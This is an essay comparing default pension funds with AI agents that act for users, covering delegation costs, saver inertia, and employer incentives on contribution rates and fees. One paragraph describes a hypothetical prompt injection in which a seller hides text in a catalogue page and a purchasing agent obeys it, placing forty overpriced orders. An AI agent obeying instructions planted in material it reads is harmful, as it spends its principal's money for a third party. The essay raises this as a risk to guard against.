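# Default pension funds as a precedent for delegating decisions to AI agents

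## Default pension funds, AI agents and the problem of acting for someone else

A default pension fund is the investment that receives a worker's retirement savings when the worker makes no choice. The employer usually picks the fund, a financial firm runs it, and the worker finds out decades later how well it did.

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can answer questions and also take actions for a user, such as booking a flight or placing an order for shares. Here too, one party acts and another lives with the result. Economists call the person who lives with the result the principal and whoever acts the agent, a meaning of "agent" that is much older than its use for software.

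Governments have spent roughly two decades trying to make default pension funds work for people who ignore them. They have capped fees, approved some fund designs, tested performance and set up public providers to compete with private ones. Which of these measures would also help people who delegate decisions to an AI agent depends on the details of both arrangements.

### How a defined contribution pension works

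In a defined contribution (DC) pension, the worker and usually the employer pay part of the wage into an account in the worker's name. The money is invested, and the balance at retirement has to produce an income. In the older defined benefit pension, the employer promises an income set by a formula, typically based on salary and years of service. The OECD's *Improving retirement incomes considering behavioural biases and limited financial knowledge* lists poor returns, inflation, and outliving the money as the risks that fall on the saver in a DC plan. In a defined benefit plan, the employer carries most of these risks.

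The DC saver also bears the fees. Suppose a worker pays in £3,000 at the end of each year for 40 years, £120,000 in total, and earns 5% a year after fees. The account would end at about £362,000. If the yearly fee were half a percentage point higher, the return would drop to 4.5% and the account would end at about £321,000, though no single statement would look unusual.

Employers had their own reasons to prefer defined benefit plans. According to Neuberger (2014), in *The shifting face of workplace pensions*, these plans helped firms to attract workers who meant to stay, to keep them, and to ease them out at the right age. A defined contribution (DC) plan does little of this. Its main advantage over private saving is that arranging pensions for a whole workforce costs less than selling them to people one by one. But many firms came to see defined benefit plans as a drain on their finances,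 and younger workers wanted a pension they could take to their next job. In *DC Pension Fund Best-practice Design and Governance*, a 2010 study of 20 well-regarded plans, Clark and Urwin asked why companies offer DC pensions. They were given three reasons: other companies do it, higher-paid staff get a tax advantage, and people need some way to retire on schedule. By the end of 2009, DC plans held $10.4 trillion of the $23.2 trillion in the 13 largest pension markets.

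Many workers never join a pension plan if they have to sign up themselves. Automatic enrolment signs them up unless they opt out. Workers who join without making a decision have not chosen an investment either, so the plan needs a default fund. In the United States, this is most often a target-date fund, which moves from shares towards bonds as the saver's planned retirement year approaches.

InvestmentNews' *Auto-enrollment, retirement plan adoption rates hit new highs in 2025, says Vanguard* traces the spread of automatic enrollment among plans administered by Vanguard, a large American fund company. In 2006, when a new pension law took effect, 10% of these plans enrolled workers automatically. By the end of 2025, 61% did, as did 79% of those with at least 1,000 members. The share was lower, about half, in a wider survey of employers reported by the trade magazine PLANSPONSOR.

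The Investment Company Institute, the American fund industry's trade body, counted $13.8 trillion in employers' DC plans on 31 March 2026. Of this, $9.9 trillion was in 401(k) plans, the standard private-sector kind, which have nearly 70 million active members according to 401(k) Specialist's *Record Retirement Assets Underscore Strength of DC System*. Morningstar's *2026 Target-Date Fund Investment Strategy* (2026) puts American target-date funds at $4.8 trillion in 2025, but this is only a rough guide to the amount in defaults, because some savers pick such a fund on purpose and some plans use another kind of default. PLANSPONSOR reports that 61% of Vanguard's savers held only a single target-date fund.

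Britain and Australia went further and compelled employers to take part. British employers have had to enrol most of their workers in a pension since 2012, though workers may opt out. Australian employers have had to pay into workers' accounts since 1992, and a worker who picks no investment is placed by default in a standard product called MySuper.

### Who acts for the saver, and who for the user

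Several parties stand between the saver and the investments. Either the employer sets up the plan, or a board of trustees sets it up and holds the savings for the members. An administrator keeps the accounts and collects contributions, and may also sell its own funds. A consultant advises the employer or trustees on which administrator and funds to use. A fund manager buys and sells the investments. All of them work on the saver's behalf, though the saver may not have chosen any of them.

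Clark and Urwin see a moral hazard here, meaning that the people who make the decisions do not bear the losses from bad ones. An employer loses none of its own money when its default fund does badly. Clark and Urwin doubt that such an employer will take as much care as the saver would, and point out that savers have no way to discipline it. The employer in turn relies on outside firms that have profits to make.

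The chain behind an AI agent runs from the user to the deployer (the company that offers the agent), the developer that trained the model, and the suppliers of tools and data. Sometimes one company has two of these roles. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper from a forum of four British regulators, warns of a "many hands problem", in which nobody in such a chain is clearly accountable for the outcome.

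Robinhood, an American share-trading app, is an example that includes all the links. In September 2026 it opened trading agents to its roughly 29 million customers, as Roberts reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (2026). The customer names the agent, picks one of two OpenAI models or one from Anthropic, and gives instructions in plain English, such as to buy $200 of Ford shares, or to check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions hold. Robinhood is the deployer, OpenAI or Anthropic is the developer, and firms such as Unusual Whales supply market data. The agent trades from a separate account, and customers can limit how much it trades at a time and require it to ask before each transaction. It is unclear who is liable if a trade goes wrong. Robinhood says that hosting an agent does not amount to giving financial advice.

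Shopping agents have less discretion so far. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment system, released on 13 November to some American subscribers, that lets agents buy things without seeing the user's card details. Every purchase needs a security check such as a fingerprint. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) reports that the company aims to give the agents more control later. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) describes a related plan in which users would set spending caps and restrict the merchants, and Visa would handle fraud and refunds.

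Unlike savers in default pension funds, users of AI agents chose to delegate. A Robinhood customer picked Robinhood, wrote the instruction and can see the trades. Once the agent is running, however, the user's position looks much like that of a saver in a default fund. The DRCF points out that an agent can compare products, accept terms and pay almost in a single step, and the user may never experience these as separate decisions.

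The parties an AI agent deals with can also manipulate it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent authorised to spend up to 50,000 rupees per order. A seller hides a line of text in its catalogue page telling any reader to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent obeys and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review.

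### What delegation costs

Michael Jensen and William Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) divides the cost of relying on an agent into three parts. Monitoring cost is what the principal spends on watching the agent and limiting what it may do, such as the fee an employer pays a consultant to check on a fund manager. Bonding cost is what the agent spends to guarantee its own good conduct, as when a manager pays for an outside audit. Residual loss is the value the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from those that would serve the principal best. Some residual loss is worth tolerating, because spending another pound on monitoring is worthwhile only if it prevents more than a pound of loss.

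Jensen and Meckling described a founder who sells shares in a company but continues to run it. Buyers expect the founder to put their own interests first, so they offer less for the shares. The founder therefore bears the cost of the expected misconduct in advance and has a reason to accept audits and limits. A default saver never makes an offer, so the employer and the fund manager face no such discount and lack that reason to accept limits. The saver also does little monitoring. In a 2017 British survey cited by the OECD, 32% of defined-contribution savers did not know how much they had saved.

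Darapaneni and colleagues apply the same three costs to AI agents, and argue that residual loss remains even if the AI has no interests of its own. They treat monitoring as a choice about how many actions a person should review. Let *a* be the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c* the cost of reviewing one action, *h* the expected harm from an unreviewed one, and *β* the rate at which unreviewed errors breed further errors. The expected cost per action is then

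T(a) = c(1 − a) + h·a(1 + βa)

and it is lowest at a = (c − h)/(2βh), provided that this falls between 0 and 1. Set β at 1.5. If the expected harm is 30% of the cost of a review, the best policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed. If it is 80%, the best policy leaves only 8%, and once harm exceeds the cost of a review a person should check everything. ChatGPT Wallet, with its check on every purchase, sits at a = 0. Robinhood lets the customer choose.

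The authors acknowledge that nobody has measured these quantities for a real agent, so the percentages only illustrate how fast the right amount of freedom shrinks as the stakes rise. The formula also assumes that a review catches the error, but someone tapping "approve" on a phone may well miss it.

Long chains add to the loss. Darapaneni and colleagues calculate that if each link loses 3% of what the principal wanted, five links lose about 14% and ten lose about 26%. The 3% is again an assumption. The calculation also assumes that losses simply compound, but a good trustee can undo a fund manager's mistake, and a consultant who takes money from the fund manager can make it worse.

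### When pay follows only one of two tasks

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) why paying an agent for results can backfire. Most jobs contain several tasks, and some are much easier to measure than others. In one of their examples, teachers who are paid according to their pupils' test scores may neglect whatever the tests leave out.

Suppose a manager of a default fund has two tasks. One is to beat a market index this year, which anybody can check. The other is to fit the investments to savers who will retire at different times and with different needs, which nobody can check for decades. Call the effort on them *x* and *y*. The manager's private cost of effort, in pounds, is

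½(x² + y²) + ½xy − 6(x + y)

The middle term means work on one task makes the other more tiring. The last term means the manager takes some satisfaction in the work and will do some of both tasks for a flat salary. If the manager also gets a bonus of *b* pounds for each unit of *x*, the manager does best by choosing x = 4 + (4/3)b and y = 4 − (2/3)b. Let a unit of *x* be worth £10 to savers and a unit of *y* £30.

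| Bonus per unit of x | Effort on beating the index (x) | Effort on fitting savers' needs (y) | Value to savers before the bonus | Total bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 4 | 4 | £160 | £0 |
| £3 | 8 | 2 | £140 | £24 |
| £6 | 12 | 0 | £120 | £72 |

With the £6 bonus, the manager works 50% harder and the measured result triples, but savers are a quarter worse off, and far more so if the bonus comes out of their accounts. Each extra pound of bonus raises *x* by 4/3 of a unit and lowers *y* by 2/3 of a unit, so it can help savers only if a unit of *y* is worth less than twice a unit of *x*. Here a unit of *y* is worth three times a unit of *x*, so a flat salary is better for savers than any bonus.

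The result depends on the two tasks competing for effort. If progress on one made the other easier, a bonus for the first would bring more of both. When the tasks do compete, Holmström and Milgrom advise keeping the bonus weak or giving the tasks to different people. An AI agent does not tire, so the assumption of scarce effort fits it loosely. It fits the companies behind the agent much better, because they have to divide staff and budgets between work they measure and work they don't.

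### When a remedy carries over

A remedy from pensions carries over to AI agents only if the failure it corrects also occurs with AI agents and the conditions that made it work in pensions hold for them too.

A ceiling on a default fund's yearly fee shows how the test works. The ceiling corrects overcharging that savers fail to notice, and it works only if a regulator can express the fee as a single number. Users of AI agents may well overlook what they pay, so a similar problem seems plausible there, but their fees are harder to reduce to one number. Robinhood is offering one of its models free until the end of 2026 and charges for the others by the amount of text they process. A ceiling on those charges would not limit whatever the company earns when an agent trades more often.

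A remedy that fails the first part of the test wastes money, but one that fails the second can do more harm, because people who believe a rule protects them have less reason to keep watch. The test also doesn't cover some dangers. For example, pension regulators have never had to stop a seller from hiding instructions to a fund manager in a catalogue page.

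## Why people stay with what was chosen for them

In most markets, a seller who overcharges loses customers, but a default fund faces very little of this pressure. Savers who dislike it can usually move to another fund in the same plan, but few do. *Damage by Default*, a report by the consultancy Decision Technology from the early years of automatic enrolment, describes a survey of over 900 British employees. Only 4% of those in default funds had ever tried to change fund.

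An employer or provider can therefore choose a bad default fund and still keep its savers. How much this matters depends on why they stay. Savers who stay because they have looked at the fund and like it don't need protection, but those who have never looked at it might.

### A company that changed the default

*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000) studies a large American health-care and insurance company that changed its 401(k) plan on 1 April 1998. Until then, workers who wanted a pension had to sign up, decide how much of their pay to save and choose among nine funds. The company then began enrolling new workers automatically. It set their contribution at 3% of pay and put all of it into a money market fund, which holds short-term debt and behaves much like a savings account. Workers could change any of this at any time. The funds on offer and the company's own contributions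 stayed the same. The company also dropped a one-year waiting period at the same time, but that had almost no effect on who joined.

After 3 to 15 months in the job, 86% of the automatically enrolled workers were in the plan, compared with 37% of workers who had joined the company a year earlier, measured at the same point in their employment. This result helped make automatic enrolment popular with governments.

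Sixty-one percent of the new workers had changed nothing. They were in the plan, saving 3%, with everything in the money market fund, a combination only 1% of earlier recruits had picked. The new workers put 16% of their contributions into shares, compared with roughly 70% for earlier recruits.

Many of the new workers would otherwise have saved nothing, which may be why they kept the default rate, but this doesn't explain everyone who kept it. Madrian and Shea calculated that if the default had only drawn in non-savers, about 53% of the new workers would have been saving 3% of their pay. The actual figure was 65%, so about one worker in eight would probably have joined anyway at a different rate but ended up at the default.

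This was one company, and the new workers had been there for 15 months at most.

### Effort, delay, skill and advice

Savers switch funds only if the gain, as they see it today, outweighs the effort of switching today. They may therefore stay because switching seems like too much effort or because the gain seems small. Economists still disagree about which matters more. In *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015) list the effort of opting out, procrastination, inattention and anchoring (staying close to whatever number came first) as possible explanations. They show that the best default depends partly on which of these explanations applies.

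The simplest explanation is that switching takes effort. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) models how people save over a lifetime and finds that the model matches workers' actual behavior when changing a contribution rate costs them about $250. Filling in a form doesn't cost that much, so the figure has to include the effort of paying attention and working out what to do. Changing funds may be harder than changing a contribution rate.

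Earlier estimates put the obstacle to joining a plan at $2,000 or more, because they were based on the assumption that a worker who doesn't join loses the tax relief and the employer's contributions for good. In Choukhmane's model, the worker can recover much of the loss by saving more later. Waiting is then less costly, so a smaller obstacle is enough to explain it.

Delay is a different problem, because people who put something off often want to do it. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* describes a survey in which, out of every 100 employees, 68 thought they were saving too little, 24 planned to save more soon, and 3 did so.

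The best test of these explanations is *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018), which randomly assigned employees of a mobile phone operator in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account. Enrolling people by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as a 50% employer match did. Further experiments traced most of the effect to two causes. People gave extra weight to costs they would bear today, and they found it tiring to think through the alternatives.

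Lack of skill matters most for the choice of fund. In *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*, Beshears, Guo and colleagues (2023) studied a British firm that enrolled new employees at an unusually high 12% of pay. The firm contributed nothing on that first 12%, but matched the next 6% pound for pound. Most employees noticed that 12% was therefore an odd rate to stay at, and after a year only 25% were still there. In comparable studies of plans with a 3% default, between 33% and 71% of workers were still at the default rate.

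Yet 66% of the same employees left their money in the default investments for the whole year. Nearly three quarters of these people had gone to the trouble of changing their contribution rate, so they knew how to make changes. Beshears and colleagues suggest that employees had some idea how much they could afford to save but little idea how to invest it. They also note that the default investments may have suited many people well enough. Their data come from a single firm and can't separate these two explanations.

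Finally, savers may take the default as advice. Madrian and Shea think many of the workers in their study assumed that the company had picked a sensible fund for them. This was a reasonable guess, although an employer may have its own reasons to pick a cautious default. The evidence for this explanation is thinner than for the others. If it is right, making it easier to switch won't help people who believe they're already following an expert's recommendation.

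Low-paid workers are the most likely to stay with the default. In Madrian and Shea's company, 74% of new workers earning under $20,000 had kept every default, against 30% of those earning $70,000 to $79,000. At the British firm, employees who stayed at 12% earned about a third less than their contribution rate would have predicted. This pattern makes sense if changing takes everyone roughly the same effort, because low earners have less money at stake. Beshears and colleagues conclude that low earners also face higher barriers, such as less experience with financial decisions.

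### Why a high fee doesn't make people leave

Suppose a saver pays in £2,000 at the end of each year for 40 years, and the investments earn 5% a year before charges. With a yearly charge of 0.5%, the account ends at about £214,000. With a yearly charge of 1.5%, it ends at about £169,000, which is about £45,000, or a fifth, less.

The £45,000 builds up gradually, so the saver never gets a bill for it. In the year after the first payment, the more expensive fund costs £20 more than the cheaper one. The difference grows to about £235 a year after ten payments and about £566 after twenty. By then the account holds nearly £57,000, so a 10% fall in the markets would reduce it by about ten times that year's extra charge.

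Delay alone can't explain 40 years of this. Let *c* be the cost of switching and *f* the extra charge for one more year in the dearer fund. Let *β* be the weight the saver gives to anything in the future, where 1 means that it counts as much as today. The saver always expects to switch next year if not now. Putting it off makes the effort feel smaller by (1 − β)c, and it adds a loss that feels like βf. Leaving interest aside, the saver waits as long as

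(1 − β)c > βf

Suppose switching takes an afternoon worth £200 and the saver gives future costs 0.7 times the weight of present ones (β = 0.7). The saver then puts off switching while the extra yearly charge is below about £86, and switches in the fifth year, when the charge passes that level. The four-year delay costs only about £200 in extra charges.

A procrastinating saver who thinks the difference in fees is a tenth of its true size waits until about the 27th year to switch, and one who doesn't know there is a difference never switches. Procrastination does much more harm when combined with ignorance than it does alone. In Decision Technology's survey, 91% of the people with a pension didn't know what it was invested in.

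### How long it lasts

People don't stay passive about everything. When it comes to how much they save, inertia wears off faster than the early studies suggested.

Choukhmane used data from more than 100 American plans and found the familiar jump in saving 12 months after automatic enrolment. After 36 months, only a modest increase remained, because workers who had not been automatically enrolled were catching up on their own.

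In a 2019 draft of the same paper, Choukhmane looked at people who changed jobs. Britain introduced automatic enrolment in stages, starting with the largest employers, so some workers moved from a firm that had to enrol them to one that didn't yet. They were about 13 percentage points less likely to join the new employer's pension than people who came to the same firm from an employer that didn't yet have to enrol its workers, and their saving was lower by 0.35% of pay. The 13-point estimate is imprecise, even with a sample of 107,795 job changers, and the true figure could be close to zero or almost twice as large. Still, it doesn't support the idea that automatic enrolment teaches people to save.

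*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much of the increase in saving remains after workers leave their employers. It studies nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both, and compares 62,430 workers who joined in the year after the change with 55,937 who joined in the year before. A simple projection from the first year gave an average increase in saving of 2.6% of income, but the full estimate was 0.6%, which is 77% lower.

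Some of the gap came from workers without automatic enrolment, who raised their contributions on their own. Only about 40% of workers accepted the first automatic increase. Many left their jobs before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and people who changed jobs cashed out 42% of their balances. The paper acknowledges that nine firms are a small sample, but it cites supporting figures from much larger groups of plans.

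These workers actively refused contribution increases and emptied accounts, both of which left them more money to spend now. Switching to a cheaper fund doesn't change how much they can spend this month, which is probably why inertia about funds lasts so much longer.

Sweden, which has the longest record, added individual accounts to its public pension in 2000, with hundreds of funds to choose from and a state-run default. The government paid for a large advertising campaign that encouraged people to choose for themselves. According to The Decision Lab's *How default retirement funds enact long-lasting financial changes*, two thirds of savers did so at first. The campaign shrank after the first year, and in later years less than 1% of new savers chose their own portfolio.

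*When Nudges Are Forever* (Cronqvist, Thaler and Yu, 2018) followed all 7.3 million savers from 2000 to 2016 and concluded that the effects of these nudges lasted nearly two decades, "if not forever". This was true of the advertising as well as the default. Most of the people who chose their own portfolio kept doing so long after the advertisements had stopped. The default may have been more attractive in Sweden than it would be elsewhere, because choosing a portfolio there meant comparing almost 900 funds. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Policy Makers Should Nudge More*, Cronqvist, Thaler and Yu themselves warn against generalising from this case.

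### Whether users of AI agents pay more attention

Someone who hands a task to an AI agent has at least decided to delegate it, and so far people who use AI for their finances seem far more watchful than default savers.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of Britain's financial regulators, commissioned a survey of 5,026 adults in April 2026, reported in *AI Consumer Research* (2026). Among people who had used AI to shop for a financial product, 62% to 80% compared its advice with other sources, depending on the product, and at most a quarter said they had followed its suggestion. But nearly all of these people were using AI to explain or suggest things, and only 9% had given it ongoing access to their accounts or data. Default savers are in a different position, because the decision takes effect without any action from them.

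The survey also covered services closer to this. The pollsters described an AI service to each person in three versions and asked whether they would use it.

| What the AI does | All adults | People who have used AI | For switching financial products (all adults) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends, and the user acts | 36% | 48% | 39% |
| Acts, but asks permission each time | 30% | 40% | 31% |
| Acts alone within goals the user has set | 20% | 28% | 21% |

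Most people had no experience of such a service, so these answers are only a rough guide to what they would do. The people most willing to delegate are also the most likely to count on protection they don't have, which is more worrying than how many are willing. The FCA divided people who use AI at least monthly into those who trust it to admit ignorance and avoid misleading them, and those who don't. Of the trusting users, 51% would let an AI act alone, compared with 21% of the sceptical ones. The trusting users were also about twice as likely to think they could make a formal complaint if they took a chatbot's advice and it went wrong (39% against 18%). Britain has no such complaints route for general-purpose AI tools.

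Knowing that AI makes mistakes may do little to make people check it. FStech's *Young investors trust AI despite gaps in regulatory understanding, warns FCA* reports on 666 British investors and would-be investors aged 18 to 40. 73% recognised that AI can be inaccurate and 86% understood the importance of checking its sources, but these figures don't show how many actually check. In the American savings survey, 68 people in 100 knew they were saving too little, but only 3 of them did something about it.

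*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 400 South Korean employees who had DC pensions. Each divided a hypothetical pension among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on how the portfolio did. They then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, one aggressive and one cautious, and could revise their own. The two portfolios came from different OpenAI models that had received exactly the same information.

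Eighty-one percent of participants changed their portfolio. Of these, 95% moved towards the AI's suggestion, on average about halfway. The final gap between the two groups' portfolios was 37% as wide as the gap between the two recommendations. People took on noticeably more or less risk depending on which model's advice they got, with no detectable improvement in return relative to risk. A short explanation of the advice had no detectable effect on how far people followed it.

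Most participants moved in the direction the AI suggested, but they kept a good deal of their own judgment. However, they had all just built their own portfolios, so they had earlier choices to stick to, unlike a person who opens a new account and tells an agent to invest sensibly. The experiment also dates from spring 2024, and people may trust today's far more capable models more.

The participants had to act to follow the AI's advice, so the 19% who did nothing kept their own portfolios. If the AI had been an agent with permission to trade, the same inertia would have left them with its portfolio in full.

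Over time, people may also become worse at noticing mistakes. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, the review for which the FCA commissioned its survey, warns that frequent users may lose the ability to judge what an AI tells them. Mills cites work by Shaw and Nave on "cognitive surrender". The review also includes accounts from debt advisers of clients who had first gone to a chatbot, received wrong information and then needed steering back to a safer course. These are anecdotes about advice, not delegation, but they are consistent with the worry that a fluent answer continues to influence people after someone has corrected it.

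### An agent that never tires

There is a good case that AI agents will reduce inertia. Mills points out that only 9% of British consumers use traditional financial advice and that £300 billion sits in accounts paying little interest. An agent could monitor a person's accounts all year, compare offers whenever a contract came up for renewal, and make the switch. Mills argues that the main benefit would be good results that "do not depend on consumers having higher capability and engaging constantly".

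Such an agent affects both sides of the decision rule, because it cuts the effort of switching to almost nothing and can calculate the gain exactly. In the fee example, it would move the saver to the cheaper fund in the first year and keep the £45,000 in the account. Low earners, who are the least likely to leave a poor default, might gain the most relative to their income.

Earlier automated portfolio services, known as robo-advisers, offer some support for this. Choi, Kim and colleagues summarise a study by Rossi and Utkus, who found that robo-advice improved diversification and the return for a given risk, most of all for people with the worst-diversified portfolios. Bianchi and Brière found that savers in employee plans paid more attention and traded more after robo-advice arrived. More trading isn't always good, but one would hardly expect these changes if automation simply made people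 inattentive.

An agent with more freedom to act removes more inertia. If it asks permission for each switch, the user still has to read a message and decide, and someone who has put off reviewing their pension for six years may put off replying too. Only an agent that acts alone avoids this delay, but then the user can't catch an error before the agent acts. People also trust this kind of agent least. In the FCA's survey, more people expected an AI that only recommends to reduce their chance of a mistake than to increase it, by 20 percentage points. For an AI that acts alone, more people expected it to increase that chance than to reduce it, by 13 points.

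Users still have to notice when an agent performs poorly. If it books a flight for the wrong day, the user soon finds out and can try another agent. But if it regularly finds insurance that costs 5% more than the best offer, the user sees a renewed policy and a reasonable price. To discover the loss, they would have to do the comparison they had hoped to avoid, or pay a second agent to check the first. They would then have to set up a new agent with new permissions and instructions. The saver in the more expensive fund is in much the same position.

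Choosing an agent themselves may not make people more alert. Most of the Swedes who responded to the advertisements in 2000 stuck with that decision too. People will probably switch banks, insurers and funds more readily than they do now, because an agent does it for them, but keep the same agent for years. Banks and insurers would then have to work harder for customers, while the company behind the agent would be less likely to lose them.

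## How employers and fund providers gain from a poor default

Savers who never look at their default fund will stay in a bad one, but whoever chooses the fund still needs a reason to pick a bad one. Most employers don't want their staff to retire poor, and they don't usually receive the excess fees when a fund overcharges.

Employers and fund providers can both gain from a poor default. An employer that matches its workers' contributions spends less when they save less. A provider earns more when savings go into its own high-fee funds. So a default can set the saving rate too low, put the money in funds that charge too much, or both.

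### Why a low saving rate can suit an employer

Most American employers with a DC plan match their workers' contributions. A typical employer might add a dollar for every dollar the worker saves, up to 5% of pay. Until the worker reaches that cap, each dollar saved costs the employer a dollar.

Bubb and Warren (2016), in *A Positive Theory of Retirement Plan Design*, work out which retirement plans employers would offer if their only aim were to attract workers at the lowest cost. In their model, firms compete by offering a wage and a pension plan. Workers take the offer that looks best and later decide how much to save. Competition leaves firms with no profit, so whatever a firm spends on matching workers' contributions comes out of wages.

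When the time comes to save, many workers give retirement only a fraction β of the weight they gave it when they took the job. They don't foresee how small the fraction will be. In the simplest version of the model, a worker saves β/(1 + β) of the wage. Someone with a β of 0.5 saves a third of it, but if they expect their β to be 0.8, they plan to save 44%. (The shares are so large because working life and retirement are equally long in the model.)

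Workers who overestimate how much they will save also overestimate how much matching money they will get. Suppose workers each produce $51,750 a year. One firm pays all of it as wages. Another pays $50,000 and matches contributions up to 5% of pay. Everyone expects to save 5% and collect $2,500, so the second job seems worth $52,500. Half of the workers do save 5%, but the other half save 2% and collect only $1,000. The match costs $1,750 per worker on average, so both firms break even. The second firm attracts all the applicants. Those who save 2% end up $750 worse off than they would have been at the first firm, while those who save 5% end up $750 better off.

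Bubb and Warren then let the firm choose a default saving rate. They assume nobody thinks about the default when picking a job, which seems realistic. A firm can therefore set whatever rate keeps the cost of matching contributions low, and use the money it saves to offer a higher wage, which applicants do notice.

One might expect the cheapest default to be zero, meaning that workers have to sign up. Whether it is depends on how people respond. Procrastinators stay at whatever default they get, including zero. Advice takers don't regard zero as a recommendation, so they choose a rate for themselves, but they accept a low positive rate because they assume somebody thought about it. Active choosers ignore the default altogether. A low positive default therefore makes procrastinators save more and advice takers save less. If there are *p* procrastinators and *t* advice takers, and the advice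 takers would have saved a share *s* of their pay, a default of *d* reduces total saving when

t(s − d) > pd

In the model, firms adopt automatic enrolment only when this holds.

Competition for workers makes it hard for even a caring employer to set a higher default. The employer would pay more in matching contributions, so it would have to offer a lower wage and would lose applicants who look only at the wage. A firm with little competition could afford a higher default, but would set one only if it wanted to. The same pressure could arise wherever customers compare prices and ignore the settings, including among companies that offer AI agents.

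### An example with 100 workers

A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each earn $50,000. It matches their contributions dollar for dollar, up to 6% of pay. When workers have to sign up, 60 of them do, and all 60 save 6%. The firm then introduces automatic enrolment at 3%. Twenty workers still save 6%, 75 save 3%, and 5 opt out.

| | Workers sign up themselves | Automatic enrolment at 3% | Automatic enrolment at 6% |
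|---|---|---|---|
| Workers saving 6% | 60 | 20 | 95 |
| Workers saving 3% | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| Workers saving nothing | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Average saving rate | 3.6% | 3.45% | 5.7% |
| Employer's matching cost per year | $180,000 | $172,500 | $285,000 |

Participation rises from 60% to 95%, which the firm could fairly advertise as a success, but average saving falls. The 35 new savers each put away 3% of pay, adding 105 percentage points in total, while 40 others drop from 6% to 3%, subtracting 120. Each of those 40 workers has $1,500 more to spend every year but loses $1,500 in employer contributions.

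The firm saves only $7,500 by introducing automatic enrolment, or $75 per worker. It saves far more by setting the default at 3% instead of 6%. If no more people opted out at the higher rate, the 6% default would cost an extra $112,500 a year. So even if automatic enrolment raises workers' saving at a particular firm, that firm may still have a strong reason to keep the default rate low.

### Do real employers behave this way?

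An employer that wanted the best for its workers would set the default contribution rate at the cap on matching, so that people who do nothing still collect the full match. Few American employers did this in the years that Bubb and Warren examine. They cite a study by Butrica and Karamcheva of plans that match at a single rate up to a cap. Among those with automatic enrolment, the average cap was 5.1% of pay and the average default was 2.8%. Some of these plans raised their workers' contribution rates every year, but even after all such increases, the average default across the plans with automatic enrolment was only 3.4%.

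Many workers also miss out on matching money, as the model predicts. In a large 2014 study, about a quarter of employees saved too little to get the full match, and they lost $1,336 each on average. *An Equilibrium Theory of Retirement Plan Design* (Bubb and Warren, 2020), the published version of the paper, adds evidence from a sample of plans and reaches the same broad conclusion.

Habit and caution could explain the low default rates equally well as Bubb and Warren's theory. An American law passed in 2006 gave employers legal protection if they followed certain rules on automatic enrolment, and 3% was the lowest starting rate that qualified. Employers may have taken this as the normal rate. The company that Madrian and Shea studied was already using 3% in 1998, before the law. Even the US government, which has no profits to protect, enrolled new staff in its pension plan at 3% when they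 needed to save 5% to get the full match.

Barr, Mullainathan and Shafir, whom Bubb and Warren quote, took a kinder view of employers, describing them as "at worst indifferent and at best positively inclined" towards getting more people to save. Some critics have worried that employers would cut their matching contributions to pay for automatic enrolment, but Andrietti (2016) notes that the evidence is purely descriptive and mixed.

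Bubb and Warren's boldest claim is that automatic enrolment may have lowered saving overall. They note that as it spread among Vanguard's plans between 2007 and 2014, the average total contribution of eligible workers fell from 7.9% to 7.5% of pay. Vanguard attributed this partly to people staying at low default contribution rates, but the period also included a severe recession.

Later research mostly goes against this claim. Reuter (2024), in *Plan Design and Participant Behavior in Defined Contribution Retirement Plans*, reviews a study by Derby, Mackie and Mortenson that used tax records from 745 firms. Automatic enrolment raised contributions by 1.28 percentage points of pay in the first year, and saving net of withdrawals was still 0.73 points higher after four years. Choi and colleagues also found a small increase at the nine firms they studied.

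Default contribution rates have also gone up. By 2023, 41% of Vanguard's plans combined automatic enrolment with automatic yearly increases, and the average employee contribution was 7.4% of pay. Employers who mainly wanted to save on matching would hardly have adopted these increases. But *Saved by Design* (2022) found that most default rates were still well below what financial planners recommend, and that many plans matched contributions above the default. Bubb and Warren seem to be right that employers have a reason to keep defaults low, but they seem to overstate how strongly employers act on it.

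Bubb, Warren and Patrick Corrigan propose a remedy in *Why Employers Make Bad Choice Architects* (CLS Blue Sky Blog). They would ban matching and have employers pay the same contribution whether or not the worker saves. An employer would then gain nothing from a low default. But a flat contribution gives workers no reason to save more themselves.

Britain deals with much of this problem by law. Since April 2019, the minimum contribution for workers covered by automatic enrolment has been 8% of the relevant earnings, including the employer's share. Employers can't enrol these workers at a lower rate, though they still save money when someone opts out.

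### How high fees can pay for the plan

Employers also influence what their workers pay in fees. A pension plan's administrator may charge the employer less if it can earn enough from the funds.

In Bubb and Warren's second model, some workers compare the funds in the plan and pick the cheapest, while others spread their money evenly over everything on offer, as many people do. Suppose a plan has one fund that charges 0.1% a year and three similar funds that charge 0.9%. A careful worker with $50,000 pays $50 a year, while a worker who spreads the same amount evenly pays $350. The extra $300 can help cover the cost of running the plan, so the employer can offer a slightly higher wage. The careful worker gets the higher wage too, and so has no reason to complain.

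In a study cited by Bubb and Warren, Ayres and Curtis looked at more than 3,500 American plans and found that savers paid fees averaging 0.78 percentage points more than those of cheap index funds sold to the public. An index fund holds the shares or bonds in a market index, so it costs little to run. More than half of the plans included at least one fund that hardly anybody should hold, because a similar one was available for at least half a percentage point less.

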